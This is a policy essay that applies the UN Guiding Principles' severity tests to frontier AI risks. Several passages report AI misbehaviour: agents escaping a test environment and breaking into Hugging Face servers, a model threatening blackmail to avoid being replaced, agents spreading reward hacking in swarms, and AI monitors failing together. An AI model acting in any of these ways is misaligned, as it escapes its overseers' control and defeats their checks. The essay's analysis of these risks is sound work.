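# Severity and salience under the UN Guiding Principles, applied to frontier AI risk

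## The Guiding Principles and the AI risks at issue

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are 31 principles, each with a short commentary, on what governments and companies should do about the harm that business does to people's rights. The UN Human Rights Council, an intergovernmental body, endorsed them in June 2011, and other bodies, including the Council of Europe, have since based their own standards on them. Any large company has more harms to address than it can address at once, and under Principle 24 it should begin with the most severe.

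Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have an unusually wide range of harms to rank. Some have already happened to particular people, such as the creation of fake sexual images of them. Others are catastrophes that have never happened and perhaps never will, such as AI helping somebody kill millions or people losing control of AI systems altogether. Whether one rule can rank all of these is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what the Guiding Principles require.

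### Origins and status

The principles came out of a failed attempt at something stricter. John Ruggie, the political scientist who led the work on them, described that attempt in *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), the report that presented the principles to the Council. An expert body under the old UN Commission on Human Rights had drafted a set of Norms that would have given companies, directly under international law, the same range of duties that states accept by treaty. Business and human rights groups fought over the draft, hardly any government supported it, and the Commission declined to act. In 2005 it instead created the post of Special Representative, with a two-year mandate to "identify and clarify" existing standards. Ruggie held the post until 2011.

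In 2008 Ruggie made a single recommendation, a framework called "Protect, Respect and Remedy", which the UN Human Rights Council welcomed unanimously. It has three pillars. States have a duty to protect people against abuses by third parties, including companies. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means they should avoid infringing them and address the harm they are involved in. Victims need better access to remedy, in court or outside it. The Guiding Principles turn these pillars into instructions. By January 2011 Ruggie's team had held 47 international consultations and visited business operations in more than 20 countries, and ten companies had tested the due diligence provisions internally. The text reflects that background. It returns often to supply chains, land, labour and armed conflict, where an investigator can usually talk to the people affected.

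The principles are not legally binding. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) expressly rules out any reading that creates new obligations under international law, and it leaves legal liability mostly to national law. It does present the corporate responsibility to respect human rights as a standard for all companies everywhere, over and above local law and whether or not the local government does its part. National courts have also moved closer to that standard. UN News (2025) reported that the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, said courts in Brazil, the United Kingdom, the United States, Thailand and Colombia had recently found that companies can be liable for abuses linked to their operations or supply chains. Still, an AI developer would not breach international law merely by ranking its risks badly. The ranking is left largely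 to the company's judgement and to whoever can put pressure on the company.

### What a company is supposed to do

The central practice is human rights due diligence, a company's continuing process of identifying, preventing, mitigating and accounting for its harm to people's rights. It has four steps. The company assesses its impacts, acts on what it finds, tracks whether the action worked, and tells outsiders how it is dealing with the problem. An actual impact is harm to someone's rights that has occurred or is occurring. A potential impact, also called a human rights risk, is harm that may occur but has not. Five of the principles matter most for ranking:

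- Under Principle 14 every company has the responsibility to respect rights, whatever its size or sector, though how it goes about this may vary with its size and with the severity of its impacts (roughly, how grave they are, how many people they reach and how far anyone can put them right).
- Under Principle 17 a company should carry out due diligence continuously, covering harm that it may cause or contribute to and harm that its business relationships link to its operations, products or services.
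- Under Principle 18 it should identify and assess its actual and potential impacts, using human rights expertise and consulting the people who might come to harm.
- Under Principle 19 it should assign responsibility and money for acting on the findings, and should fit the action to its own part in the harm and to its leverage, meaning its power to change the conduct of whoever is doing the harm.
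- Under Principle 24, if it has to choose, it should first prevent and mitigate the impacts that are most severe, or that delay would make irremediable.

A company about to release an image generator should first work out who might be harmed. One obvious group is women and girls whose photographs somebody will turn into pornography. Before launch, this is a potential impact. To address it, the company should talk to people who have experienced this abuse, give a team the authority and budget to block such requests, count those that get through, and publish what it has done. Once a user makes such an image of a real person, the impact is actual. If the company caused or contributed to it, under Principle 22 it should help to provide a remedy. If its product is merely linked to the harm, the company need not provide the remedy itself. Lawyers could dispute which of these describes an image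 generator with weak filters.

The same steps are harder to apply to a catastrophe. Under the commentary to Principle 18, the purpose of an assessment is to understand "the specific impacts on specific people, given a specific context of operations". A developer can find people hurt by sexual deepfakes and ask them what would have helped, but it can't do this with the victims of a pandemic that hasn't happened. The commentary does allow a company to consult independent experts when it can't consult the people at risk.

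### Risk to people and risk to the company

Most large companies already keep a list of risks, and the risks on it are usually risks to the company, such as lawsuits, fines or a fall in the share price. Human rights due diligence uses the same word for something else. The commentary to Principle 17 lets a company fold the process into its ordinary risk management, but only if it looks past the dangers to itself and includes dangers to rightsholders, the people whose human rights are or may be affected. The UN human rights office drew the line again in the United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), usually known as the Interpretive Guide: a human rights risk is one that the company's operations pose to people, separate from any risk that the harm then poses to the company. (The Guide adds that the two are increasingly related, and that for risks to people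 severity weighs more than probability.)

Ranking risks by harm to people can produce a very different order from ranking them by loss to the company. A harm to people who can't sue, or who never learn that an algorithm turned them down, may cost the company nothing and still belong near the top of the first ranking. The gap widens with catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than everything it has. An accident that kills ten thousand people might bankrupt the developer, and one that kills a billion could not cost it any more than that. A developer that worries about catastrophe only as a threat to its business has therefore not yet done what Principle 17 requires.

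### The B-Tech project

The Guiding Principles do not specifically address software. The UN human rights office started the B-Tech project in 2019 to apply them to technology companies. According to the magazine UN Today, the project gives practical guidance and advice on interpreting the principles, runs a group in which some of the biggest technology companies compare their problems in private, offers investors a tool for questioning companies about their business models, and does separate work on generative AI.

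B-Tech's newest work concerns product design. At a meeting in Geneva in July 2026, B-Tech and Business for Social Responsibility, an organisation that advises companies, launched an effort to write due diligence tools for teams that build AI products. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), a summary of the meeting, gives early 2027 as the planned date for a practical guide. The guide is meant to cover downstream products, which companies customise or fine-tune from a foundation model. This focus is sensible because a great many companies build such products and few of them have a human rights team. But much of the worry about catastrophe concerns the earlier decision to train and release the foundation model.

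Other UN work has a similar emphasis. *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), by the UN's expert Working Group on business and human rights, covers the buying and use of AI systems. In 2026 the UN human rights office reported to the Human Rights Council on states' duties to people when AI is used in welfare offices, policing and border control. That report, summarised in CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, does recommend that states avoid some uses entirely where the risk cannot be mitigated. For companies, according to a Council of Europe handbook, there is not yet any general AI-specific guidance on the corporate responsibility for human rights, although B-Tech has made recommendations on generative AI. A frontier developer that wants to include a catastrophe in its ranking of human rights impacts therefore has to work mainly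 from the general text of the 2011 Guiding Principles.

### Two families of harm

Present harms are those AI already does to people. They include sexual deepfakes and, according to bereaved families who have sued developers, chatbots encouraging someone to commit suicide. Discriminatory decisions are less visible. Suppose a welfare office uses a model to choose whose benefits to investigate, and the model has learned from years of decisions that singled out one ethnic group. Members of that group lose their payments while an inquiry drags on, and no official can explain why the system picked them. The report that CADE summarises describes this mixture of reproduced discrimination and opaque technology, which makes the harm hard to see and challenge.

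Catastrophic risks are risks of mass death or comparable harm to a whole society or to humanity. Misuse could cause such harm if, for example, a small group used a model to make and release a dangerous pathogen it could not have made alone. Another possible cause is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. This can happen without anyone intending harm.

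How seriously to take either depends partly on what the models can do. By late 2026 the strongest models work as agents, pursuing a goal over many steps and writing and running code with little human direction. In July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents escaped the company's test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. According to OpenAI's account, reported in Euronews' *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full access to one. Anthropic, Meta and others have reported similar incidents during testing. The break-in was far from a catastrophe and does not prove that one is coming, but it shows agents getting past barriers their developer had put up to contain them, a step that most loss-of-control scenarios require.

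The division between the families of risk only roughly matches the division between actual and potential impacts. Next month's deepfakes are also potential impacts, though very likely ones. The Hugging Face break-in has already happened, but people care about it mainly because of what a more capable system might do.

### Türk's speech

The UN's human rights leadership has now put both families on its agenda. On 7 September 2026, Türk opened the Council's 63rd session with a speech on wars, repression and inequality that also covered AI. In *HRC63*, Türk (2026) said he shared the concern of industry insiders that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity". He called AI too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off. Prothom Alo's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*, a news agency report of the speech, describes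 the escape example as an apparent allusion to the July break-in.

He wanted "cast iron guarantees" on safety and security. At a minimum, he wanted the countries that host AI development or sit in its supply chains to agree on red lines that nobody may cross, with independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry. In the same passage, he asked for attention to AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment. Earlier, he had accused technology companies of using freedom as cover for exploiting people's data.

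It is hard to tell how literally Turk meant "existential", a word that usually refers to human extinction or something about as final. Farge, in *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*, reported for Reuters that the risks his office had in mind included disruptions to services, communications and democratic systems, which are much less severe. A week later, Turk wrote an open letter to governments and AI developers. Jamaica Observer's *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* (2026) quotes its warning of "irreversible change" that would affect future generations. According to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), the letter also described self-regulation as "nowhere near sufficient", both for addressing existing harms and for keeping autonomous models from getting around human safeguards.

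The speech has no legal force, and the Council cannot bind states. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) makes that point and also discusses red lines that already exist in law. The European Union's AI Act bans social scoring, emotion recognition at work and several other practices. These bans all concern what somebody does to people with an AI system, and none limits what a system may be capable of, which was the threshold Türk had in mind. Lawmakers have so far found it easier to draw lines around uses of AI than around its capabilities.

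Türk could name both families of risk in one passage without ranking them, but a developer has to rank them because it has a limited number of people who can build safeguards. Time they spend blocking sexual images of real women is time taken from stopping a model from helping someone create a pathogen. The images are a near certainty, and each one hurts a person who can be found and asked about it. The pathogen may never exist, and if it did, there might be few people left to compensate. This raises the question of whether one ranking can cover both.

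## When a speculative risk counts as a human rights risk

A company can rank only the risks it has listed, and the Guiding Principles do not make clear how it should decide which risks to list. This hardly matters for a clothing firm, because its worst risks, such as a factory collapse or child labour, have all happened somewhere. It matters more for frontier AI developers, because some of the dangers that people urge them to consider have never happened.

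### The tests for a potential impact

The definitions in the United Nations' Interpretive Guide imply three tests for whether a speculative risk counts as a human rights risk: the harm has not happened yet but could, it is connected to the company's own activities or business relationships, and it would remove or reduce someone's ability to enjoy their human rights.

The phrase "may occur" sets no minimum probability, so it covers a one in a billion chance as well as a one in two chance. How far a low probability should lower a risk's priority is a separate question that arises only once the risk counts as a human rights risk.

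The connection test excludes more risks, because harm done by a company's customers or suppliers counts only if it is linked to the company's own operations, products or services. A pathogen attack is connected to a developer if the terrorist group designed the pathogen with the help of the developer's model, but not if the group worked from a textbook and used the model only to write emails. A catastrophe caused by a rival's model is harder to classify. Under the OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which takes much the same approach to connection, a company contributes to a harm only if its part is substantial. But giving someone else an incentive to do the harm can be a contribution, so a developer whose hurried releases push its rivals to skip safety tests can't be sure that it hasn't contributed.

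To meet the rights test, the company has to identify the rights at stake, but it need not know the victims' names. The Guide's account of scope includes people whom pollution will affect only later. Mass death engages the right to life, and Türk's open letter, as Global Issues reported it, also named food, privacy, health and security among the rights that unchecked AI development threatens. A loss of control in which nobody dies is harder to classify. People might live comfortably under AI systems they could no longer overrule. The nearest right is probably the right to take part in public affairs, in Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

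Almost any disaster scenario involving an AI model passes these tests, so the list will stay finite only if something else limits it.

### Foreseeability

Under the commentary to Principle 18, a company assessing its impacts typically studies the context, identifies who may be affected, lists the relevant rights and projects how its activity could harm those people. The "how" matters most, because a projection has to connect something the company does to something that happens to people, with at least some idea of the steps in between.

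The Guide has a separate standard for abuses that "could not reasonably have been foreseen". Outsiders should judge the company by how well and how quickly it prevents a recurrence and helps the victims. This passage is about companies with too many suppliers to check, and for them it is sensible. A clothing firm that a subcontractor has deceived can still end the contract and see that the workers get compensation. After an irreversible loss of control, the developer might not be able to respond at all. A mistake about what is foreseeable therefore does far more harm with a catastrophe than with an ordinary abuse, which the company can still respond to.

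According to the Guide, a company's claim that it didn't know of a risk is unlikely to satisfy anyone if it should reasonably have known through due diligence. A developer that never tests whether its model can help design a pathogen therefore can't claim afterwards that the pathogen was unforeseeable. The developer also may not wait for its own data, since the Guide lists news, expert reports and campaigns by non-governmental organisations among the sources that can inform an assessment.

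Two scenarios in the OECD's guidance show how this applies to misuse. In the first, a firm sells worker-monitoring software to a company with a reported record of unlawful union busting, which uses it to decide whom to sack for organising. The firm has contributed to the harm, because both the software's design and the customer's history made abuse likely. In the second, the firm gives an academic institution access for a study of productivity, and the institution secretly monitors its own staff. The firm has not substantially facilitated this harm, since neither the stated use nor the customer gave it reason to expect abuse. A frontier developer can't vet hundreds of millions of users this way, but having so many doesn't make misuse less foreseeable. The developer may have no reason to suspect any particular user and still be able to foresee that somebody will try almost anything the model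 can do.

The OECD's table of ranking factors puts likelihood, probability and foreseeability in one column, as if they were the same thing, but foreseeability is different from likelihood. An engineer can foresee that a well-built dam might fail and still think it very unlikely. The first firms to sell asbestos exposed their workers to a very likely harm that nobody had foreseen. If a company treats "unlikely" as meaning "unforeseeable", it will drop an improbable catastrophe from its list before assessing how severe it would be. The guidance does not recommend excluding risks this way. A company whose system carries both unlikely but very severe risks and likely but milder ones should show that it is considering and monitoring both.

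### Known odds, disputed odds and bare possibilities

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risks, whose odds people can measure, from uncertainties, whose odds they can't. For AI, it helps to divide uncertainties into two kinds. With the first, people can describe how a harm would come about but disagree, perhaps wildly, about how likely it is. With the second, a bare possibility, nobody can rule out the harm or describe how it would happen.

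The probability of deepfake abuse is roughly known. Suppose an image generator receives ten million requests a month, one in a thousand asks for a sexual image of a real person, and the filter stops 95% of those. Users would then make 10,000 attempts and get 500 images. The next month's figures will probably be similar, and the developer can check by counting. Nobody seriously disputes that the harm is foreseeable. The OECD gives explicit images made for harassment and blackmail as an example of a grave impact, and the European Union's ban on AI-generated sexual images made without consent, which Euronews described in advance, took effect in December 2026. The UN Secretary-General has also proposed a pledge, set out in a United Nations press release, that would bar companies from letting their AI generate sexual images of children and require them to detect, report and remove such images.

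People know roughly how a biological attack would happen but not how likely it is. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but it tried and failed to make biological weapons in the early 1990s before killing people with the nerve gas sarin. Among other things, it lacked practical know-how, which a capable model might supply. The OECD includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uses in its examples of high-risk uses, and explicitly considers how AI could lower the barriers to entry. Estimating the risk, however, requires multiplying several guesses. If, for illustration, there is a 1% to 10% chance that a competent group tries in a given year, a 1% to 10% chance that a model's help makes the difference, and a 10% to 100% chance that the resulting attack kills millions, the combined risk is between one in 100,000 and one in 100. Two careful people could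 therefore differ a thousandfold without either making an obvious mistake. Experiments can narrow the middle guess, for instance by comparing how far novices get with and without a model, but they provide little evidence about how many groups will try.

The probability of loss of control is also disputed, and people disagree about which steps belong in the calculation as well as how likely each step is.

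Suppose someone claims that a large enough training run might set off an unknown physical process that wrecks the planet. No one can refute this with certainty, but it is a bare possibility and does not count as a human rights risk under Principle 18, because a developer could not project how the harm would occur. The developer also would not know which experts to ask and would have no reason to think that the training run made the disaster more likely rather than less. A company that listed this risk would have to list any number of others like it.

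Some sceptics would put loss of control in the same class, since many accounts of it amount to a very intelligent system finding some way to win. This is a fair criticism of the vaguer accounts. The usual answer is that a beginner can be sure of losing to a strong chess program without knowing which moves will beat them. The description of a risk therefore need not be complete, and a workable standard might be that it is specific enough to suggest a safeguard. If the fear is that agents will break out of a test environment, developers can respond with stronger isolation, better logs and a reliable way to shut the agents down. The only response to the unknown physical process is never to train a model, and the same conclusion would follow from any invented danger.

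A risk can also move from one class to another as people learn more. The UN Global Compact's *Digital and Emerging Technologies and Human Rights* classifies generative models and agentic systems as emerging technologies, with uncertain effects on human rights, and notes that many remain untested at scale. Under its guidance, companies should still do due diligence on them.

### The evidence on loss of control

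The International AI Safety Report, written by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the broadest review of the science. The second edition, published in February 2026, judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. It also noted that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes good test results weaker evidence of safety. Such a review can establish what specialists know and where they disagree, but this one gives no probability of catastrophe. The second edition also came out five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

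Surveys do produce probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the mean was about 16%. Another group, asked about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI, gave a median of 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so these answers depend heavily on wording. They also vary widely from person to person. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, while many others gave almost none. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and they answered in 2023, before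 AI agents could do much.

Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) found a similar split in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, a study of a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", someone with a record of accurate short-range predictions, put it at 0.38%. Months of argument between the two groups, with rewards for persuading the other side, barely narrowed the gap.

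*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that forecasters have no comparable past events to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so their numbers are guesses, despite their apparent precision. This is a strong objection to using 5% or 0.38% in a ranking, but a much weaker reason for leaving the risk off the list. Half the researchers who answered the broader question in the survey by Grace and colleagues put the chance at 5% or higher, so it would be strange to call the danger unforeseeable.

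Observed misbehaviour is a different kind of evidence. Farge reported that a spokeswoman for Türk's office, speaking after his speech, cited the July break-in as a sign that capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards. But engineers found and documented the breach, so it did not amount to a loss of control.

Türk's remark about AI that blackmails its developers recalls an earlier experiment. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues placed 16 models in fictional companies. In one scenario, a model learned from emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, then one of the strongest models, threatened to expose the affair in 96% of trials. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options, so the figure does not measure how often models would do this in ordinary use, but the experiment shows that a model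 can resort to blackmail without anyone asking it to.

Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026) is more recent and much larger, with 17 preregistered experiments on about 20,000 agents running on six frontier models. Reward hacking is cheating by getting credit for a task without really doing it. When agents that rarely cheated on their own saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of them cheated. Seeing the cheat rejected instead made little difference, and the agents kept cheating on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

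The experiments undermine the assumption that agents fail independently. Suppose a developer uses three agents to check a fourth, and each checker alone would let a bad action through 2% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail together about once in 125,000 cases. If one checker's lapse makes the next one likely, joint failures could be hundreds of times more common. Safeguards that rely on AI systems watching each other therefore need testing as a group. The 44% is not a probability of catastrophe or anything close to one, since an agent that fakes a test result is not trying to escape human control.

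This evidence shows that several of the steps a projection needs can happen, which is more than anyone can show for a bare possibility. It is not enough to estimate how often the catastrophe itself would occur.

### Anthropic's expected threshold

One developer has already acted on a forecast. In November 2026 Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public. It disclosed that it had met the threshold in its own safety policy for AI-accelerated progress, which covers AI speeding up the development of further AI. The threshold applies if the company observes such a speed-up or expects one. Anthropic based its decision on future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

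Fast AI development doesn't itself harm anyone's rights. It is relevant to loss of control because developers would have less time to find the faults in one model before using it to help build the next. Some suspicion of the forecast that later models will speed up this work is reasonable, since a company about to sell shares has a strong incentive to talk up its progress. But the forecast is specific enough to test, because everyone at Anthropic will be able to see whether the work speeds up.

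The form of the decision matters more here than its subject. Assessing any potential impact means acting on an expectation. A developer that treats an expectation as sufficient under its own safety policy would find it hard to argue that its human rights assessment must wait until somebody has been hurt. (Which risks the developers' policies cover, and by what criteria, is a separate question.)

### Foreseeability and precaution

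International human rights law already covers some harms that have not happened. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, interpreted the right to life in its General Comment No. 36 (2018). It said that a state's duty extends to "reasonably foreseeable threats and life-threatening situations that can result in loss of life", and that the state can breach this duty even if nobody dies. The duty covers threats from private persons and companies, but it requires only reasonable measures that do not impose a disproportionate burden. The Committee discussed autonomous weapons but not AI systems that escape human control, so anyone applying the comment to loss of control has to argue from its general wording. The comment addresses states, so it affects developers only if a government regulates them.

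The UN human rights office's 2026 report on AI also addresses states. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* dates it to 18 June, some weeks before the break-in. García Salamanca's *State Obligations in the Digital Age* gives the fullest summary of its legal argument. A state's duty begins when it knows or ought to know of a risk. It ought to know of risks already documented in the scientific literature. One precedent is the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in its waters, though nobody proved who laid them. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships.

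Alongside foreseeability, the report invokes the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental law. In the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The principle therefore addresses what somebody should do while they still don't know enough, whereas foreseeability concerns what they ought to have known. Suppose a developer's tests leave it unclear whether a new model could help an amateur make a pathogen. The risk is foreseeable, so it belongs in the assessment. Under a precautionary rule, the unclear result would also be a reason to hold the model back until the developer could show it was safe. García Salamanca describes precaution as shifting the burden of proof from the people who might be harmed to the state that wants to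 deploy the system.

Applying this report to loss of control requires some extrapolation. The documented risks in García Salamanca's summary are biased algorithms, discriminatory results and automation errors. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre and CADE both describe the report's precautionary recommendation as covering particular uses by states, including military uses. The report does treat agents acting on their own, and on each other, as a complication for due diligence. But its strongest remedy is to refrain from deployment, which comes too late for risks that arise during testing. OpenAI's agents, for example, reached Hugging Face's servers from a test environment.

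In an interview with UN News in February 2026, Türk similarly compared AI companies to drug companies, which may have to test a product for a long time to identify its risks before selling it. He wanted AI companies to assess human rights impacts when they design, roll out and market their tools. The comparison works well for a chatbot that might harm distressed teenagers, because a careful trial with volunteers could show how often that happens. It works less well for catastrophes. A drug trial can estimate how often harm occurs by counting the patients who fall ill, but nobody can repeatedly stage small losses of control over AI to count how many end badly.

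Precaution does not make a bare possibility count as a human rights risk either. Neither a developer nor a bridge builder could ever prove that no unknown process would destroy the planet. The 2026 report ties risk assessment to the best available science, a standard it takes from a 2025 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights on the climate emergency. A precaution needs some scientific support, even if that science is uncertain.

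### Whether a warning is evidence

Developers have said that their work might end in catastrophe, which seems enough to make the risk foreseeable. Global Issues reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the week before Türk's letter, warning that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing for enough time to build safeguards against agents going rogue, and leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed. TRT Haber's *Dev yapay zeka şirketlerinin çalışanları* reported an open letter in which more than 1,000 senior employees and researchers at AI and technology companies called for slower development. Outside the industry, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts want a global moratorium, according to the title of Business and Human Rights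 Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

An obvious objection is that a warning is not evidence. People who build a technology may exaggerate its power out of pride, or because they want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. They also read each other's warnings, so a thousand signatures on a letter are not a thousand independent observations. When Türk says that he shares the concerns of industry insiders, he lends them his authority but adds no new facts.

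Warnings about an AI catastrophe are good evidence of what developers know, but poor evidence of how likely the catastrophe is. Suppose an engineer at a chemical plant writes to the directors that a tank may burst. The engineer could be mistaken, and the letter does not make the tank any more likely to burst. But if it does burst, the directors can't claim that nobody could have foreseen it, and if they did nothing to check the tank, they will look negligent even to people who thought the engineer was unreliable. Warnings about AI can likewise put a risk on the list, provided they describe some route to the harm, but the developer has to look elsewhere for its probability.

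The trade association techUK (2026) told its members that scrutiny of technology companies was shifting towards whether harms were foreseeable and preventable, and whether companies addressed them when they happened. This may give developers a reason to say nothing and commission no research. The Guide's test of what a company should reasonably have known partly guards against this, because a silent developer is still expected to know what its competitors have published about very similar models. The protection is weaker when a risk can be found only by testing a model that nobody outside the developer can access. In his letter, Türk called on governments to make human rights due diligence mandatory for frontier companies, to require reports of serious incidents and to verify what the models can do. Without measures like these, a developer can keep such a risk from being identified by not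 looking for it.

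## Severity: scale, scope and irremediability

After listing a risk, a company has to judge how bad the harm would be for the people it reaches. In one sentence of the commentary to Principle 14, the United Nations tells companies to judge severity by an impact's "scale, scope and irremediable character". Nothing else in the Guiding Principles defines those terms or explains how to weigh them against each other. Tromp (2016) tried to fill this gap in *Assessing Business-Related Impacts on Human Rights*. The official definitions are in the 2012 Interpretive Guide.

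### The definitions

Scale is the gravity of the impact for each person affected. Scope is the number of people who are or will be affected. Irremediability is any limits on restoring those people to a situation at least equivalent to the one they were in before the harm.

Under the Guiding Principles, scale is how grave a harm is and scope is how many people it affects. These terms can confuse readers because engineers use "at scale" to describe harm to a great many people, which is scope. The torture of one prisoner is enormous in scale but has the smallest possible scope, while a chatbot that gives ten million people a slightly wrong train time does minor harm across a very wide scope. The third criterion, irremediability, can also confuse because some practitioners name it by its opposite. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025) uses "remediability", and greater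 remediability makes a harm less severe.

The United Nations' Guide does not define gravity any further, so Tromp relied on dictionaries. It does describe a class of gross human rights abuses, which generally includes genocide, slavery, torture, enforced disappearance and systematic discrimination. A company that risks involvement in any of these should always give that risk priority. On Tromp's reading, any adverse effect on someone's rights counts as an impact, however slight.

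Scope includes everyone affected, whether or not they have any dealings with the company. Tromp describes an assessment of a pineapple plantation in Costa Rica owned by the fruit company Dole. The assessors found that dust and noise were spoiling the homes of people who lived along the plantation's main roads and did not work for Dole. They would probably have missed this if they had stopped at the plantation's boundary. An AI developer that counted only its users would make the same mistake, because it would leave out people such as a child whose face ends up in a sexual image and who has probably never used the image generator.

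A harm can be irremediable even though its victims receive a remedy. The commentary to Principle 25 counts apologies, compensation and fines as forms of remedy, and a family can receive all of these after a death. The death is still irremediable, because the test is whether the person harmed is restored to their earlier situation. Money counts only to the extent that it achieves this, so the loss of an eye is irremediable whatever the compensation. Back pay comes close to restoring a worker whose employer withheld a month's wages, unless the worker lost a home in the meantime.

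### Rules of use

According to the Guide, an impact need not have more than one of these characteristics "to be reasonably considered" severe. One may therefore be enough, but someone has to judge whether it is in each case. Tromp goes further. His rating table gives at least "very severe" to any irremediable harm, even if it is not grave and affects only one person. That can't be right in every case. If a chatbot reveals a stranger's shoe size, nobody can make the listener forget it, but the harm is trivial.

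The Guiding Principles use severity both as a threshold and as a ranking. As a threshold, it helps determine how elaborate a company's due diligence must be and whether the company should report on it formally. The United Nations gives the example of a firm with fewer than ten staff that trades minerals from a conflict zone. Despite its size, the firm needs procedures that match the severity of the abuses linked to the mines. The same would apply to a ten-person laboratory about to release a model that could help design a pathogen.

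When a company ranks impacts by severity, each impact's place depends on the others the company has found. Biased CV sorting might rank first at a firm that sells only recruitment software but much lower at a frontier developer that must also consider pandemics, even though the harm to applicants is the same. The applicants could fairly object to this, but under the official guidance the ranking determines only the order in which a company addresses impacts. The developer remains responsible for the lower-ranked ones, and under the Guide it should remember that a minor harm can become serious if nobody deals with it.

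Benefits do not enter the calculation. The Guide rules out any human rights equivalent of a carbon offset, so a developer can't subtract the patients its model helps to cure from the children its model helps somebody to abuse. Nor can it argue that a catastrophic risk is less severe because the same technology might prevent other catastrophes. (That may be a good argument for building the technology, but it belongs in a different calculation.)

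### Harm beyond repair

Some harms, such as death, are irreparable from the moment they happen. The OECD's example of an irremediable AI harm is a chatbot that recommends self-harm or violence to a user, which is irremediable at least when the user acts on it. If someone dies, the company can compensate the family and fix the chatbot for other users, but only prevention could have helped the person who died.

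Other harm becomes irremediable while the company waits. In the Guide's example, an employer could reinstate unfairly dismissed workers the following week, but after a long delay they may have had to move away for other work. Principle 24 makes this a separate ground for priority, so a moderately severe harm can move ahead of others if delay would make it irremediable. For example, a sexual image may be in three places an hour after it is posted and in thousands by the end of the week.

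Delay can matter in a similar way before any harm has occurred. A developer can choose not to publish the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers needed to run it), but it can't get them back once other people have downloaded them. By then it has lost its best chance of preventing an attack that uses the model, even if that attack is years away or never comes.

A harm can also destroy the people and institutions that would have repaired it. The Guide does not discuss this, but its phrase "any limits on the ability to restore" covers it, because restoration requires someone able to carry it out. The 1994 genocide in Rwanda left the country with few working judges and lawyers, and by the late 1990s more than 100,000 suspects were in prison, most of them awaiting trial. Rwanda rebuilt its courts partly with money and training from other countries, and the UN set up a tribunal in Tanzania for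 the leading suspects. A global catastrophe would leave no unharmed country to give such help. Loss of control could have this effect without killing anyone. If AI systems ran the courts, banks and communications that people would need to take power back, the victims would be alive but unable to get a remedy.

### When there is nobody to restore

Extinction meets the criteria, as something like eight billion irremediable deaths. The definition concerns restoring "those affected", which seems to suppose that some of them are still alive, so a very literal reading might exclude extinction because nobody would be left to restore. But that reading would also exclude a single death, and the Guide treats impacts on the right to life as a case where severity or irremediability may be self-evident.

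This leaves out everyone who would have lived afterwards. People who never exist have no ability to enjoy rights, so nobody can take it from them. Scope does include people whom pollution will harm later, but those people will exist. The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, which legal experts adopted in 2023, go further than most texts in giving rights to people not yet born, but even they define future generations as those that will exist.

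In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war. Parfit believed the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild a civilisation that might last for an extremely long time. With today's population of about 8 billion, the first war would kill about 7.9 billion people, so the second is only about 1% worse in scope. Irremediability widens the gap a little, since survivors could rebuild hospitals and courts for each other, but it doesn't capture the loss of the long future Parfit had in mind.

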